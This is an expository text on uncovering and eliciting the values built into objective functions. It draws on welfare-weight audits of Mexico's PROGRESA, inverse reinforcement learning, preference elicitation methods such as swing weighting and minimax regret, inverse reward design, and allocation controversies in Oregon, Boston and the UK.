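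Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, extend the idea to machine-learning classifiers that decide who gets something valuable, such as a loan. They prove that for any classifier trained to minimize its errors, some set of welfare weights would make its decisions optimal for a social planner. If the planner can divide the resource finely, each person's weight is k/m, where m is how much that person would gain from a little more of the resource and k is the same for everyone, so people who would gain less have higher weights.

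A yes-or-no decision determines the weights less precisely, because many sets of weights can fit it. The only condition is that weight multiplied by gain must be at least as high for everyone the classifier accepts as for anyone it rejects. Since some set of weights always meets this condition, finding one is not evidence that anyone chose it. An auditor learns more by asking whether anyone would defend the weights.

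### Mexico's anti-poverty program

Björkegren and colleagues did a full audit of this kind on PROGRESA, a program the Mexican government began in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if children attended school and the family saw a doctor regularly. The program ranked households within each poor community by a poverty score. Indigenous households ranked about 60% higher than others that were similar in income, size, and the age and education of the household head, which might suggest the program favored them.

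A household can rank highly because the policy values it more or because it would benefit more. To separate the two, Björkegren and colleagues used an experiment built into the program's launch. Of 506 villages, the government randomly chose 320 to start in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000. Comparing the two groups showed how much different kinds of household gained in consumption, children's health and school attendance. The researchers then looked for the values that best explained the ranking of 7,767 households, using this formula for the value of paying a household:

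welfare weight × (β₁Δv₁ + β₂Δv₂ + β₃Δv₃ + α)

Each Δv is the household's estimated gain in one outcome, each β is the value the policy places on that outcome, and α is the value of receiving the money regardless of its effects.

Indigenous households gained much more than others, especially in consumption. Once the researchers accounted for this, the apparent favoritism disappeared. The table shows their estimates as ratios. It also covers the revised score that the government adopted in 2003 and the researchers' 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents.

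| Compared with an otherwise identical household, one that … | 1999 score | 2003 score | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| is indigenous counts | 0.84 times as much | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| has twice the income counts | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| has one more member counts | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| has a head who finished middle school counts | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

The 1999 score therefore gave extra weight to poor households, large households and those with less education, but not to indigenous ones. If it had weighted all households equally, indigenous households would have ranked even higher.

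The 0.84 figure is less certain than the finding that the favoritism disappears. When the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or used only the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking, the weight on indigenous households became slightly favorable, though still much smaller than the ranking alone would suggest.

In a 2026 summary, *The hidden values in government policy decisions*, Björkegren and colleagues say that residents' values largely match the program's but that residents favor indigenous households. The ratios in the table show a bigger mismatch on education. The 1999 score gave a household with an educated head about half the weight of one without, while residents weighted the two almost equally. Residents' answers on income and family size were too imprecise to establish any preference.

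The program's documents emphasized children's health and education, yet these two outcomes account for less than 1% of the benefit implied by the ranking. Receiving the money accounts for about 55% and higher consumption for about 45%. This gap may reflect a conflict between stated and actual aims. But parents partly choose how much to spend on health and schooling, and for such outcomes β measures only how far the policy's valuation differs from the parents' own. A value near zero may therefore mean that policymakers trusted parents to decide. The estimates for health and education are also imprecise.

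The method must assume that some characteristics affect how much a household gains without affecting the weight the policy gives that household. Data cannot establish this. Björkegren and colleagues used details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. Without this assumption, the analyst could attribute the whole ranking to welfare weights rather than benefits, and the model would fit just as well. The policy's designers may also have been wrong about who would benefit, in which case the inferred weights describe the policy but not what its designers wanted.

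### Auditing a system before deployment

The method can also be used before a policy takes effect. Björkegren and colleagues propose testing a draft policy by ranking a sample of households under the proposed rule, inferring the values the ranking implies, and comparing them with the stated aims. They add in their summary that outsiders can do this without the policymakers' permission. For example, a local group could audit a proposed vaccine allocation and present the results at a public hearing. The difficult part is estimating who benefits, and the best source for those estimates is a randomized pilot.

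Suppose the ambulance service is considering planning software from a company that won't disclose its formula. The service's stated policy is that all lives count equally, so w should be 1. In a trial run, the software recommends (4, 6), which implies a w between 1.5 and 3 and appears to violate the policy. But if a rural crew actually saves four lives rather than the estimated two, the same plan implies a w between 0.75 and 1.5, which is consistent with the policy. An error in the estimated benefits can therefore look like a value judgment or hide one.

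This method works better on software than on human decision-makers because the auditor can run software as many times as necessary. Suppose the software takes the number of lives saved by a rural crew as an input. The auditor raises that number gradually from zero, and the recommendation changes from (10, 0) to (4, 6) at 1.2 lives. In a weighted sum, the change happens when the input times w equals 3, so the auditor can conclude from the repeated runs that w is 2.5, where a single decision gave only a range.

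The auditor can use the same series to test whether a weighted sum is the right model. If w is 2.5, the recommendation should change again, to (0, 8), when the input reaches 2.4. If the software still recommends four city crews at 3 or 4 lives, it probably has a rule protecting city cover, and the auditor needs a different model. An auditor who tested only inputs below 2.4 would miss this.

### Why behavior alone does not settle the values

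Ambulance services also make decisions in sequence, as when a dispatcher sends out crews over the course of a day and each choice affects which crews are free later. Inferring a reward function from such behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). The observed action a* in each situation s has to be at least as good as every alternative a, counting both the immediate reward and the value V of the situations that may follow:

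r(s, a*) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here p is the probability of reaching situation s′ next, and γ is again the discount on future rewards. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this condition for any behavior, because both sides equal zero. Ng and Russell recognized that many other rewards usually fit too, and proposed preferring those that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin. This rule selects a reward, but the observed behavior doesn't show that it is the true one.

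Potential-based shaping produces more reward functions that fit the observed behavior. When the added rewards leave the best behavior unchanged, observing that behavior can't reveal whether the reward function includes them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2023) works out which differences between reward functions can't be detected from each kind of data, and when those differences matter.

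Whether the difference between two inferred weights matters depends on how the analyst uses them. Weights of 1.6 and 2.9 both lead the ambulance service to (4, 6), so an analyst who only wants to predict this year's plan can use either. If new roads let a rural crew save three lives instead of two, a weight of 1.6 still leads to (4, 6), but a weight of 2.9 leads to (0, 8), which leaves the city with no crews.

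A deeper problem is that people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) treats behavior as the result of two unknowns: what someone wants and how they turn wants into actions. Suppose the managers choose (10, 0). They may be competent and place little extra weight on rural lives. They may care a great deal about rural lives but misread their own data. Or they may care about nothing and be copying last year's plan. All three explanations fit the decision, and more decisions of the same kind won't show which is right.

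Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some badly wrong accounts of a decision are about as simple as the true one, so choosing the simplest account isn't enough. An analyst also has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and those assumptions are themselves partly value judgments.

This objection is weaker against an audit of optimization software. If the auditor can confirm that the solver finds the true optimum of whatever formula it receives, only one of the two unknowns, the formula, remains to be inferred. The objection applies fully to committees, oncologists, and neural networks trained to imitate them. It also affects inverse reward design, which treats a reward function that somebody wrote as evidence of what that person wanted.

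Observing decisions under different conditions partly solves the problem of multiple rewards. After the new roads open, (4, 6) is optimal only if w is between 1 and 2. The original range for w therefore narrows to between 1.5 and 2 if managers keep that plan, or to between 2 and 3 if they switch to (0, 8). A change in conditions helps only if it puts a switching value inside the remaining range. If a rural crew's total rose from 2 lives to only 2.1 instead, (4, 6) would be optimal for w between about 1.43 and 2.86, so keeping it would rule out very little.

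The analyst can use the full remaining range of weights in the next decision rather than only its midpoint. If different weights in that range favor different plans, the analyst can show the managers those plans and ask them directly which they prefer.

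## Asking people about the solutions: preference elicitation

An implied trade-off, such as valuing one rural life at 1.5 city lives, is a fault in an objective function only if the people the function should serve would reject it. The analyst therefore has to find out what they would accept, and preference elicitation does this through structured questions. Few people can give a reliable exchange rate when asked directly, so most methods use easier questions and calculate the rate from the answers.

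### Asking about ranges instead of importance

*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) identifies 12 errors that often keep people from setting useful trade-offs. One is to ask how important an attribute is without saying how much it could change. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, uses safety as an example. People tend to give safety a very high weight because it sounds important, even when the least safe option is almost as safe as the safest.

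Swing weighting avoids this by stating the range. The analyst lists the worst and best level of each attribute among the plans under consideration. Panel members imagine a plan with every attribute at its worst level, then choose the attribute they would most like to raise to its best. That change, or swing, gets 100 points, and they rate the other swings against it.

Suppose an ambulance panel is considering the plans from (10, 0) to (4, 6). Across these plans, city lives saved range from 12 to 30, and rural lives saved from 0 to 12. The panel gives 100 points to the full swing in city lives and 80 to the full swing in rural lives. Each city life is then worth 100/18, or about 5.6 points, and each rural life 80/12, or about 6.7. A rural life counts as 1.2 city lives, so w = 1.2.

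If the analyst had asked only about importance, the panel might have called city and rural lives equally important, meaning that w should be 1. If the analyst had then given the two ranges equal weight, 12 rural lives would have counted as much as 18 city lives, making w 1.5. With ranges that covered every affordable plan, from 0 to 30 city lives and 0 to 16 rural lives, the same answer would have made w about 1.9.

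Judging attributes by importance instead of swing weight is a hard mistake to unlearn. Parnell and Trainor (2009) report in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* that their students say they understand swing weights, then make this mistake again when an attribute feels familiar.

The analyst can check the result with a trade-off question, asking how many extra city lives the service would have to save to make up for losing one rural life. The panel should answer 1.2. If it answers 3, one of the two questions has probably confused people. The British guide also recommends asking people to rank the swings before they rate them, because people asked again give the same ranking much more reliably than the same ratings.

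### Asking only what the decision requires

A service can often choose a plan without knowing the exact weight. Minimax-regret elicitation uses this to keep the questioning short. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, define regret in three steps, where U is the set of all objective functions u that fit the answers so far:

- Pairwise regret, R(x, x′) = max over u in U of [u(x′) − u(x)], is the most that choosing x instead of x′ could lose.
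- Maximum regret, MR(x) = max over x′ of R(x, x′), is the most that choosing x could lose against any alternative.
- Minimax regret is the lowest maximum regret that any permitted solution achieves.

Suppose the service knows only that w is between 1 and 2. The table shows how far each plan could fall short of the best one, in points of 3x + 2wy.

| Plan | Shortfall if w = 1 | Shortfall if w = 2 | Maximum regret |
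|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (7, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (4, 6) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If the service had to decide now, (7, 3) would be the safest choice, although no value of w makes it the single best plan. But the service can first ask another question, such as whether the panel would give up 1.5 city lives to save one rural life. If the panel says no, w is at most 1.5 and no plan can beat (10, 0). Maximum regret then falls to zero, and the service doesn't need to know whether w is 1.1 or 1.4. *RIGA* (2023) describes the general procedure of asking questions until minimax regret drops below a tolerance.

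Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply the idea to reward functions. They ask people only yes-or-no questions about whether the reward for an action in a given situation is at least some number b. They point out that people may still call a situation good because of what it leads to, whereas a reward should cover only the situation's immediate value.

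The method's guarantees assume that people never make mistakes. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) notes that inconsistent answers can leave no weights that fit all of them, and that calculating minimax regret may take too long for a live conversation.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) presents an elicitation method that copes better with errors. People compare whole outcomes of a policy, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplants and equity, whereas earlier studies of organ allocation often asked which of two patients should come first. The first phase of questioning quickly eliminates weights that conflict with the answers, and the second narrows the rest to any chosen precision. Participants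 answered about 40 questions each. Measured by their combined weights, current American policy achieved 66% of the best score possible with hindsight, and a policy optimized for those weights achieved 95%.

### When no weight fits the answers

The ambulance panel has valued a rural life at 1.2 city lives, which makes (10, 0) the best plan. Suppose the analyst shows the panel that plan, and the panel rejects it in favor of (7, 3). At w = 1.2, (10, 0) scores 30 and (7, 3) scores 21 + 7.2 = 28.2. (7, 3) scores higher than (10, 0) only if w is above 1.5, so no single weight fits both the panel's stated valuation and its choice of plan.

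If the panel means both answers, the hidden value judgment is the additive form. The formula 3x + 2wy adds the same amount for every rural life, whether the countryside has six crews or none. The panel may value lives at 1.2 to 1 and also think everyone should have an ambulance within reach. The analyst can measure how much the panel values this access by asking about one crew at a time. Each crew moved to the countryside lowers the score by 3 − 2.4 = 0.6. If the panel would move a third crew but not a fourth, the third is worth at least 0.6 city lives more to the panel than the formula gives it, and the fourth is worth less than 0.6 more.

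A separate term for rural cover that levels off after a few crews would fit these answers. The British guide routinely uses such curves. In its example of an emergency call system, raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds about 50 points, but raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10.

A curve won't help if the value of one attribute depends on another. A panel member might say, for example, that the value of a third rural crew depends on whether a rescue helicopter covers the same valleys. The guide warns analysts not to ignore "it depends," because adding up attributes is valid only when the trade-off between any two of them doesn't depend on the level of a third. Morton and Fasolo, in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA*, call failing to develop independent criteria a serious trap for the unwary analyst. Braziunas and Boutilier use a more flexible form, which scores interacting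 attributes together and then adds the group scores. Rural crews and helicopters would share one score, and the rest of the formula could stay additive.

More flexible forms require more questions. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if the analyst assumes only that more of each attribute is never worse, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of attributes, which is one reason they assume a weighted sum. They also tested this assumption by having language models predict people's other choices from their answers and written explanations. None predicted better than the weighted sum. This supports using a weighted sum for heart transplants, but doesn't show that one would suit ambulances.

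### Detecting an objective that nobody included

A program can also search people's rankings for the missing attribute. If the only objective is to maximize total lives saved, a panel that prefers (7, 3) to (10, 0) appears irrational, because it is choosing 27 lives over 30. *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction* (Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Allmendinger, 2022) treats such choices as a sign of a hidden objective, which matters to the decision-maker but is not included in the optimization.

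One algorithm optimizes a few attributes for a while, then shows the decision-maker five solutions to rank. It measures how strongly each attribute on a longer list of candidates correlates with the ranking. It then continues the search, optimizing only the attributes that best explain the ranking.

Shavarani and colleagues tested this on standard mathematical problems with simulated decision-makers, repeating each test 40 times. On one problem with 10 candidate attributes, the algorithm did almost as well as an optimizer that knew the true preferences from the start, except with one type of decision-maker. On the same problem with 4 or 20 candidates, it brought almost no improvement.

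The algorithm can find only attributes that someone has listed as candidates. If the list included the longest rural waiting time, the algorithm might detect from the ambulance panel's rankings that the panel cares about it. Otherwise, it would have to explain the rankings using the other attributes on the list. Short lists seem to be common. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research showing that firms often include too few criteria when evaluating strategic options.

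### Choosing the most revealing cases

Ranking five solutions or answering any other question takes a person's time, so it matters which cases the analyst shows. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning developed several ways to find the cases where a reward function is most likely to be wrong.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward function as evidence about what its designer wanted. Designers check a function against the situations they have in mind, so it provides little evidence about what they want in other situations. Suppose the ambulance service wrote its formula when a rural crew saved four lives a year, so that (4, 6) was the best plan with or without a modest bonus for rural cover. The designers had no reason to add the bonus, so its absence is weak evidence that they didn't care about rural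 cover.

Inverse reward design makes this precise with a probability:

P(written function | true weights w) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the score that the true weights give to the behavior the written function produces in the designer's test environment. β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula gives a probability for each possible set of true weights, given the written function. If two sets of weights were equally likely before and rate this behavior equally well compared with the alternatives in the test environment, they remain equally likely.

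The experiment used a grid world called Lavaland. A simulated designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and staying off the grass, and tests it on a map of dirt and grass. The robot is then deployed on a map where 5% of the squares are lava, which the designer forgot. A robot that optimizes the reward function as written may drive through the lava. A robot using inverse reward design treats the weight on lava as uncertain because the test map had none, so it plans for the worst of the plausible weights and goes around. This worked reliably when the robot could identify each type of terrain. It worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and sometimes classified it as the target.

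The robot's caution also makes it avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the main way to solve this problem would be to ask the designer follow-up questions.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, ask the questions before the agent acts. Their method, ReQueST, first learns from recorded behavior how the environment works. It then invents four kinds of hypothetical behavior and asks a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe:

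- behavior that the current reward model scores highest, which may be getting points it doesn't deserve
- behavior that it scores lowest, to check that it has the right idea of danger
- behavior on which several versions of the model disagree
- behavior unlike anything the person has labeled so far

The model learns from the labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. The highest- and lowest-scoring behaviors are extreme solutions, like the best and worst ambulance plans.

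In a navigation task with a trap, ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe position without the agent entering one. Agents trained by two older methods failed 75% of the time. But Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that an agent would rarely come across the trap in training, which severely disadvantaged methods that learn only from real experience. The study also used simulated people, who always labeled correctly.

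The hypothetical cases need to be realistic as well as informative, and ReQueST has a setting that controls this balance. In a car-racing game, ReQueST worked best when every invented drive was physically possible, but in the navigation task it needed impossible jumps to reach the trap.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method that searches for revealing environments instead of revealing behavior. The designer writes a reward function that works in a few traffic scenes. The method uses inverse reward design to estimate which other functions the designer might have meant, then searches a sample of new scenes for the one that would best distinguish them. The designer sees how the car behaves there, revises the function and gets another scene.

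Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's own institution tried the method on a simplified lane-merging task. The reward functions they wrote with it led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than those they wrote using random scenes or scenes chosen for heavy traffic. Some of the most revealing scenes looked easy. In one, the automated car crashed on a nearly empty road with only two other cars. In others, the car narrowly avoided a collision, so a search for rule violations alone would have missed them. The method needs a simulator and a realistic supply of scenes, and it can miss important failures.

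These experiments are small by today's standards, and two of the three used no human participants. Zilberstein and colleagues' transplant study is a more practical successor, in which each question also depended on earlier answers but real people gave the answers.

Likewise, in the ambulance example, asking a panel to compare (10, 0) with (9, 0) reveals little about its members' values, since almost everyone wants the tenth crew to work. Asking them to compare (10, 0) with (7, 3) separates those who care only about the number of lives saved from those who also want rural cover.

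### Whether the questions create the answers

All these methods assume that people already have preferences before they are asked. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff have argued that people often construct their preferences while answering, so the wording of a question partly determines their answers. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a low chance of a larger prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino later did the same with their own money.

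Fischhoff's article *Value Elicitation* (1991) contrasts two views. The first is that people have an answer to almost any clearly worded question about their values. The second is that they have firm values only on familiar matters and must work out the rest from more basic values. Few people have thought about how many city lives a rural life is worth, so the ambulance panel probably has to work out an answer.

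This offers another explanation for the panel's contradiction. The panel's rate of 1.2 came from rating swings, while its rejection of (10, 0) came from choosing between plans. People whose prices for bets disagree with their choices between them might be inconsistent about ambulances in the same way. The additive form could be fine, and the two kinds of question could have drawn the panel's attention to different things.

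The analyst can test whether the panel's rejection of a plan depends on the wording by presenting the same choice in different ways. One version describes the plans by crews, with ten in the city and none in the countryside, or seven and three. Another describes them by lives saved, with 30 in the city and none in the countryside, or 21 and 6. In a third, the analyst asks how many lives the panel would give up to have one crew in the countryside. If the panel rejects the all-city plan every time and gives the same reason, the rejection probably reflects something the panel values. If it rejects the plan only when the description mentions crews, the analyst should ask what the word brings to mind before changing the formula.

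Redundant questions also let the analyst measure how consistent people's answers are. Some tools, for example, have people compare every possible pair of options, which gives more answers than the calculation needs. But consistent answers aren't necessarily sincere, because people who learn that their answers conflict may change one just to end the session. A badly worded question can also mislead everyone in the same way.

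The objection therefore rules out treating one answer to one question as a person's true weight. It is weaker against a range of weights drawn from several question formats, especially if every weight in the range leads to the same plan. Even if people construct their preferences during questioning, an objective still needs weights, and weights that people worked out while looking at the consequences are better justified than a number someone entered because it looked small.

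### Whose preferences count

The British guide separates the people whose preferences set the weights from the experts who estimate how each option performs. A paramedic can estimate how many lives a rural crew saves, but that knowledge gives them no special authority over what a rural life is worth. The guide allows one person to do both jobs, but the analyst should then keep their two kinds of answers separate.

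Combining different people's weights requires another value judgment. Suppose ten panel members from the city set w at 1 and five from the countryside set it at 3. The optimizer selects (4, 6) with the average weight, about 1.67, and (10, 0) with the median, 1. Parnell and Trainor have people with outlying views explain them, then repeat the vote until the group agrees on an order, and only then average the weights. They record any remaining disagreement and test whether it would change the decision. It would in this example, so the service shouldn't choose between the average and the median without recognizing that this choice determines the result.

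The people who apply a decision can change it too. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes officials who set an algorithm's goals from staff who make the final decisions. Its example is an employment service where an algorithm recommends training for job seekers and caseworkers can overrule it. On a benchmark dataset, caseworkers who could change only a limited number of recommendations still had a large effect on which values the system achieved. Similarly, a dispatcher who keeps sending rural crews to city emergencies could undo the effect of the weight the ambulance panel chose. The panel should therefore consult dispatchers before it sets the weight and explain to them what the weight is for.

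### When to revise the intuition instead

If people reject an optimum, the objective or their first reaction may be wrong. Officials in Oregon changed their method after a public outcry over a ranked list of medical treatments. But revising the objective after every outcry would make it pointless, because it would only confirm what people already thought.

The analyst can start by checking the factual beliefs behind the panel's reaction. Members might reject (10, 0) because they believe a rural crew saves as many lives as a city crew. If they accept the plan once they learn the real figures, the objective can stay as it is. The analyst can also remind them that (7, 3) saves three fewer lives a year than (10, 0). Some members may then decide they care less about rural cover than they thought.

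Another test is whether people would accept their reason in other cases. A member who says nobody should be without an ambulance can consider an island with 12 residents, where a crew would save one life in 50 years. If the member wouldn't station a crew there, the principle needs a limit, such as a minimum population, and the objective should include that limit. Philosophers call adjusting principles and judgments to each other "reflective equilibrium", a term from John Rawls.

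If the panel members still reject (10, 0) after learning the facts, hearing what they would give up by choosing another plan, and considering other cases, the analyst should change the objective by adding a term for rural cover. The analyst then runs the optimizer again and shows the panel the new best plan, which the panel may reject for some other reason.

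## Three public allocation systems whose results exposed their values

In Oregon, Boston and the United Kingdom, people objected to the results of an official ranking or optimization, and officials had to work out whether the fault lay in the values behind the objective, in the data, or in the way they had introduced the result. The objections came at different stages. Oregon withdrew a draft, Boston dropped a timetable it had already approved, and the UK had been allocating livers by its formula for years.

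### Oregon's list of medical treatments

In 1987, the Oregon Legislature realized that it had no satisfactory way to allocate money for health care, according to Coffman's history of the state's response. Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, to more residents by covering fewer treatments. A commission of five physicians, four members of the public, a nurse and a social worker would rank pairs of conditions and treatments, such as appendicitis and surgery to remove the appendix. The legislature would then decide how much to spend, draw a line on the list where the money ran out, and pay for everything above it. It couldn't save money by removing people from the program or paying doctors less, so a treatment's rank could decide whether poor Oregonians received it.

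The commission's 1990 draft ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness, the cost of a treatment divided by the health it is expected to produce. Hadorn's *Oregon priority setting process* gives the standard argument that funding treatments in that order gets the most health from a fixed budget. The commission measured health with an early form of the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in poor health as less than a full year.

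Oregon's draft ranking appeared to put tooth caps above surgery for acute appendicitis, which can be fatal. Depending on where the legislature set the funding cutoff, the state might have paid for the caps but not the surgery. The commission withdrew the draft after a public outcry.

Invented figures show how a cost-effectiveness formula can produce this order. Suppose a $40 cap improves a patient's quality of life by a tenth for four years, which counts as 0.4 healthy years, and a $6,000 appendectomy adds 50 healthy years. The cap ranks higher because it costs $100 per healthy year, while the appendectomy costs $120. The formula in effect compares one appendectomy with the 150 caps that the same money would buy, which together add 60 healthy years. People shocked by the ranking are probably comparing one appendectomy with one cap.

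Hadorn thought the draft had failed because it clashed with the duty to rescue. People feel obliged to save an identifiable person who is about to die, and many don't accept that small improvements for 150 others could outweigh saving that person. If Hadorn was right, the hidden value judgment was the decision to add up small benefits without limit, and better data would not have removed it.

In an article asking whether cost-effectiveness analysis had failed in Oregon, the physician David Eddy put more of the blame on how the state had carried it out than on the method itself. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996) later found evidence for that view in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*. They compared the order of treatments on Oregon's lists with the order implied by published estimates of cost-effectiveness. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree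 completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the 1990 draft it was −0.08. A list that really ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness should have scored well above zero, so the draft's oddities are weak evidence of what the principle would produce if applied properly. The 1991 list, which the commission made after giving up on ranking by cost-effectiveness, matched the published estimates better, with a correlation of 0.39.

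This weakens Hadorn's evidence more than his argument, because the cap still ranks first in the invented figures above, which contain no errors. Oregon could have tested the two explanations by correcting its estimates for caps and appendectomies, recalculating their ranks and seeing whether people still objected, but it changed the method instead.

Under the method the state settled on, commissioners first ranked broad categories of care, using public input and their own judgment. Within each category, they ranked treatments by their effect on health and how well they worked, using cost only to break ties. In July, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the new list had 709 procedures, starting with treatment for bacterial pneumonia and ending with treatment for babies born without brains. The commissioners' value judgments were now public, so people could dispute them.

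Oregon still needed federal permission, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused on August 3, 1992, on the grounds that the plan would discriminate against disabled people and so violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. HHS's *Medicaid: Rejection of Oregon's Comprehensive Waiver* (1992) cites the telephone survey that Oregon had used to learn how residents rated different states of health. Such ratings can lower the priority of disabled people. If respondents rate life with a certain disability at 0.6 of full health, a treatment that saves someone with that disability scores 0.6 for each extra year, while the same treatment scores 1 for someone who returns to full health.

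The outcry over tooth caps had not revealed this problem, and the survey stayed in the process after the commission changed its method. Yet the benefit scores that used the survey had little effect on the order of the final list. If Oregon had reranked the treatments without those scores before it applied, it could have learned that it was risking a federal rejection for little change in the list. The federal government approved a revised plan in 1993. According to Coffman, about 1.5 million Oregonians have gained coverage through the program.

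### Boston's school timetable

Starting high school before 8 a.m. seems to harm teenagers' learning, but many American high schools do it anyway. One reason is that the same buses serve several schools in turn. Scharfenberg explains in *Computers Can Solve Your Problem. You May Not Like The Answer* that Boston could not start its high schools later without also changing the hours of its elementary and middle schools. In 2017, the city asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to find a better timetable for its 125 schools. The researchers had also written a program to reroute the city's school buses, which took 50 buses off the road that fall and saved almost $5 million.

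Best Practice AI, a site that catalogs uses of AI, lists three objectives for the timetable: fewer buses, more students starting after 8 a.m. and more satisfied parents. The district also wanted to spread early starts more fairly. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) reports that most parents preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30, and that only 10% of white students started before 8:00 under the old timetable, so the early starts fell mainly on other children. The program narrowed a vast number of possible timetables to a few hundred thousand, which the researchers could explore more thoroughly. Campus Safety's *Boston Public Schools to Change Start Times in 2018* quotes the superintendent as expecting that up to 80% of high schools could start after 8:00.

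The School Committee approved new start times in December 2017. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that the vote was unanimous and the reform was the first of its kind in 30 years. The plan would have changed the hours of 85% of schools. Parents were furious, and the new times never took effect.

The Boston Teachers Union's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students* makes three complaints that call for different remedies. It objects that children as young as four would have to start school at 7:15 a.m., that some elementary schools' start times would shift by as much as two hours, and that officials had relied on an algorithm without being open about the process.

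The complaint about four-year-olds concerns the values in the objective. With shared buses, a later start for teenagers usually means an earlier one for somebody else. It takes a value judgment to decide how many teenagers must benefit to justify sending a small child to school at 7:15, and few people in Boston had thought about that question until they saw the timetable.

The complaint about two-hour shifts is different, because a large change disrupts jobs and child care even if the new hours are as good as the old ones. None of the three objectives that Best Practice AI lists rewards keeping a school's present hours. A program that optimized only those objectives would change a school's hours for any gain, however small.

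The district could have separated objections to the new hours from objections to the disruption by asking parents to imagine that the new timetable was already in force and someone was proposing to bring back the old one. Parents who would welcome that proposal dislike the new hours, while those who would oppose it dislike the disruption. A limit on how far each school's hours could move, or several years' notice, might have won over the second group.

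Better consultation would have told the district which families objected to what before the committee voted, though it would not have made the 7:15 start any later. The researchers could have responded to those objections. *From School Buses to Start Times*, another version of the Boston paper, describes a model that can include any number of community objectives. For example, the district could have forbidden any school to move by more than an hour and asked for the best timetable under that rule. Comparing that timetable with the unrestricted one would have shown how many more buses the rule required and how many fewer high schools could start late.

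Best Practice AI also reports that the plan would have harmed many Black and brown families, although the district had meant to reduce inequities. A timetable can spread early starts more evenly across racial groups and still harm these families. An objective that counts how many children in each group start early does not measure how much an early start burdens each family. A parent with fixed shifts may lose a job over a change that a parent with flexible hours can manage.

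Boston kept its old start times. According to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* (2019), the School Committee then approved a policy that lists measurable objectives for any future timetable. This reverses the order of events in 2017, when most families learned what the objectives implied only after the program had optimized them. Arthur Delarue, one of the MIT researchers, later worked on start times in San Francisco. UVA Darden's *Optimization for school schedules* (2025) presents that work as a success that drew on the lessons of Boston.

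### The UK's score for donor livers

Until 2018, British transplant centers generally received livers from donors in their own region and gave them to the patients who needed them most. In March of that year, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme. For most livers donated after brain-stem death, a program now ranks adults across the country by their Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines the score as the patient's expected survival with the liver on offer minus their expected survival without a transplant. The group that recommended the score in 2014 was looking for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list.

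The score counts survival only up to five years. A patient who would live for 40 years with a new liver therefore gets no more credit than one who would live for five.

In a 2024 study, researchers calculated scores for about 1,800 patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh. The table gives the medians for two age groups.

| | Ages 25–49 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
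| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival after a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older group's median score is almost twice as high, and nearly all of the difference comes from the first row. Predicted survival without a transplant differs by 598 days between the groups, while predicted survival after one differs by only 26 days because the cap leaves little room for it to vary. The standard measures of liver disease had the same medians in both groups. Yet some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for a transplant, whereas many younger patients had to become severely ill first.

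In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (2024), Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon a patient will die without a transplant. They find this ironic, because the score was adopted mainly because it would also take account of survival after a transplant.

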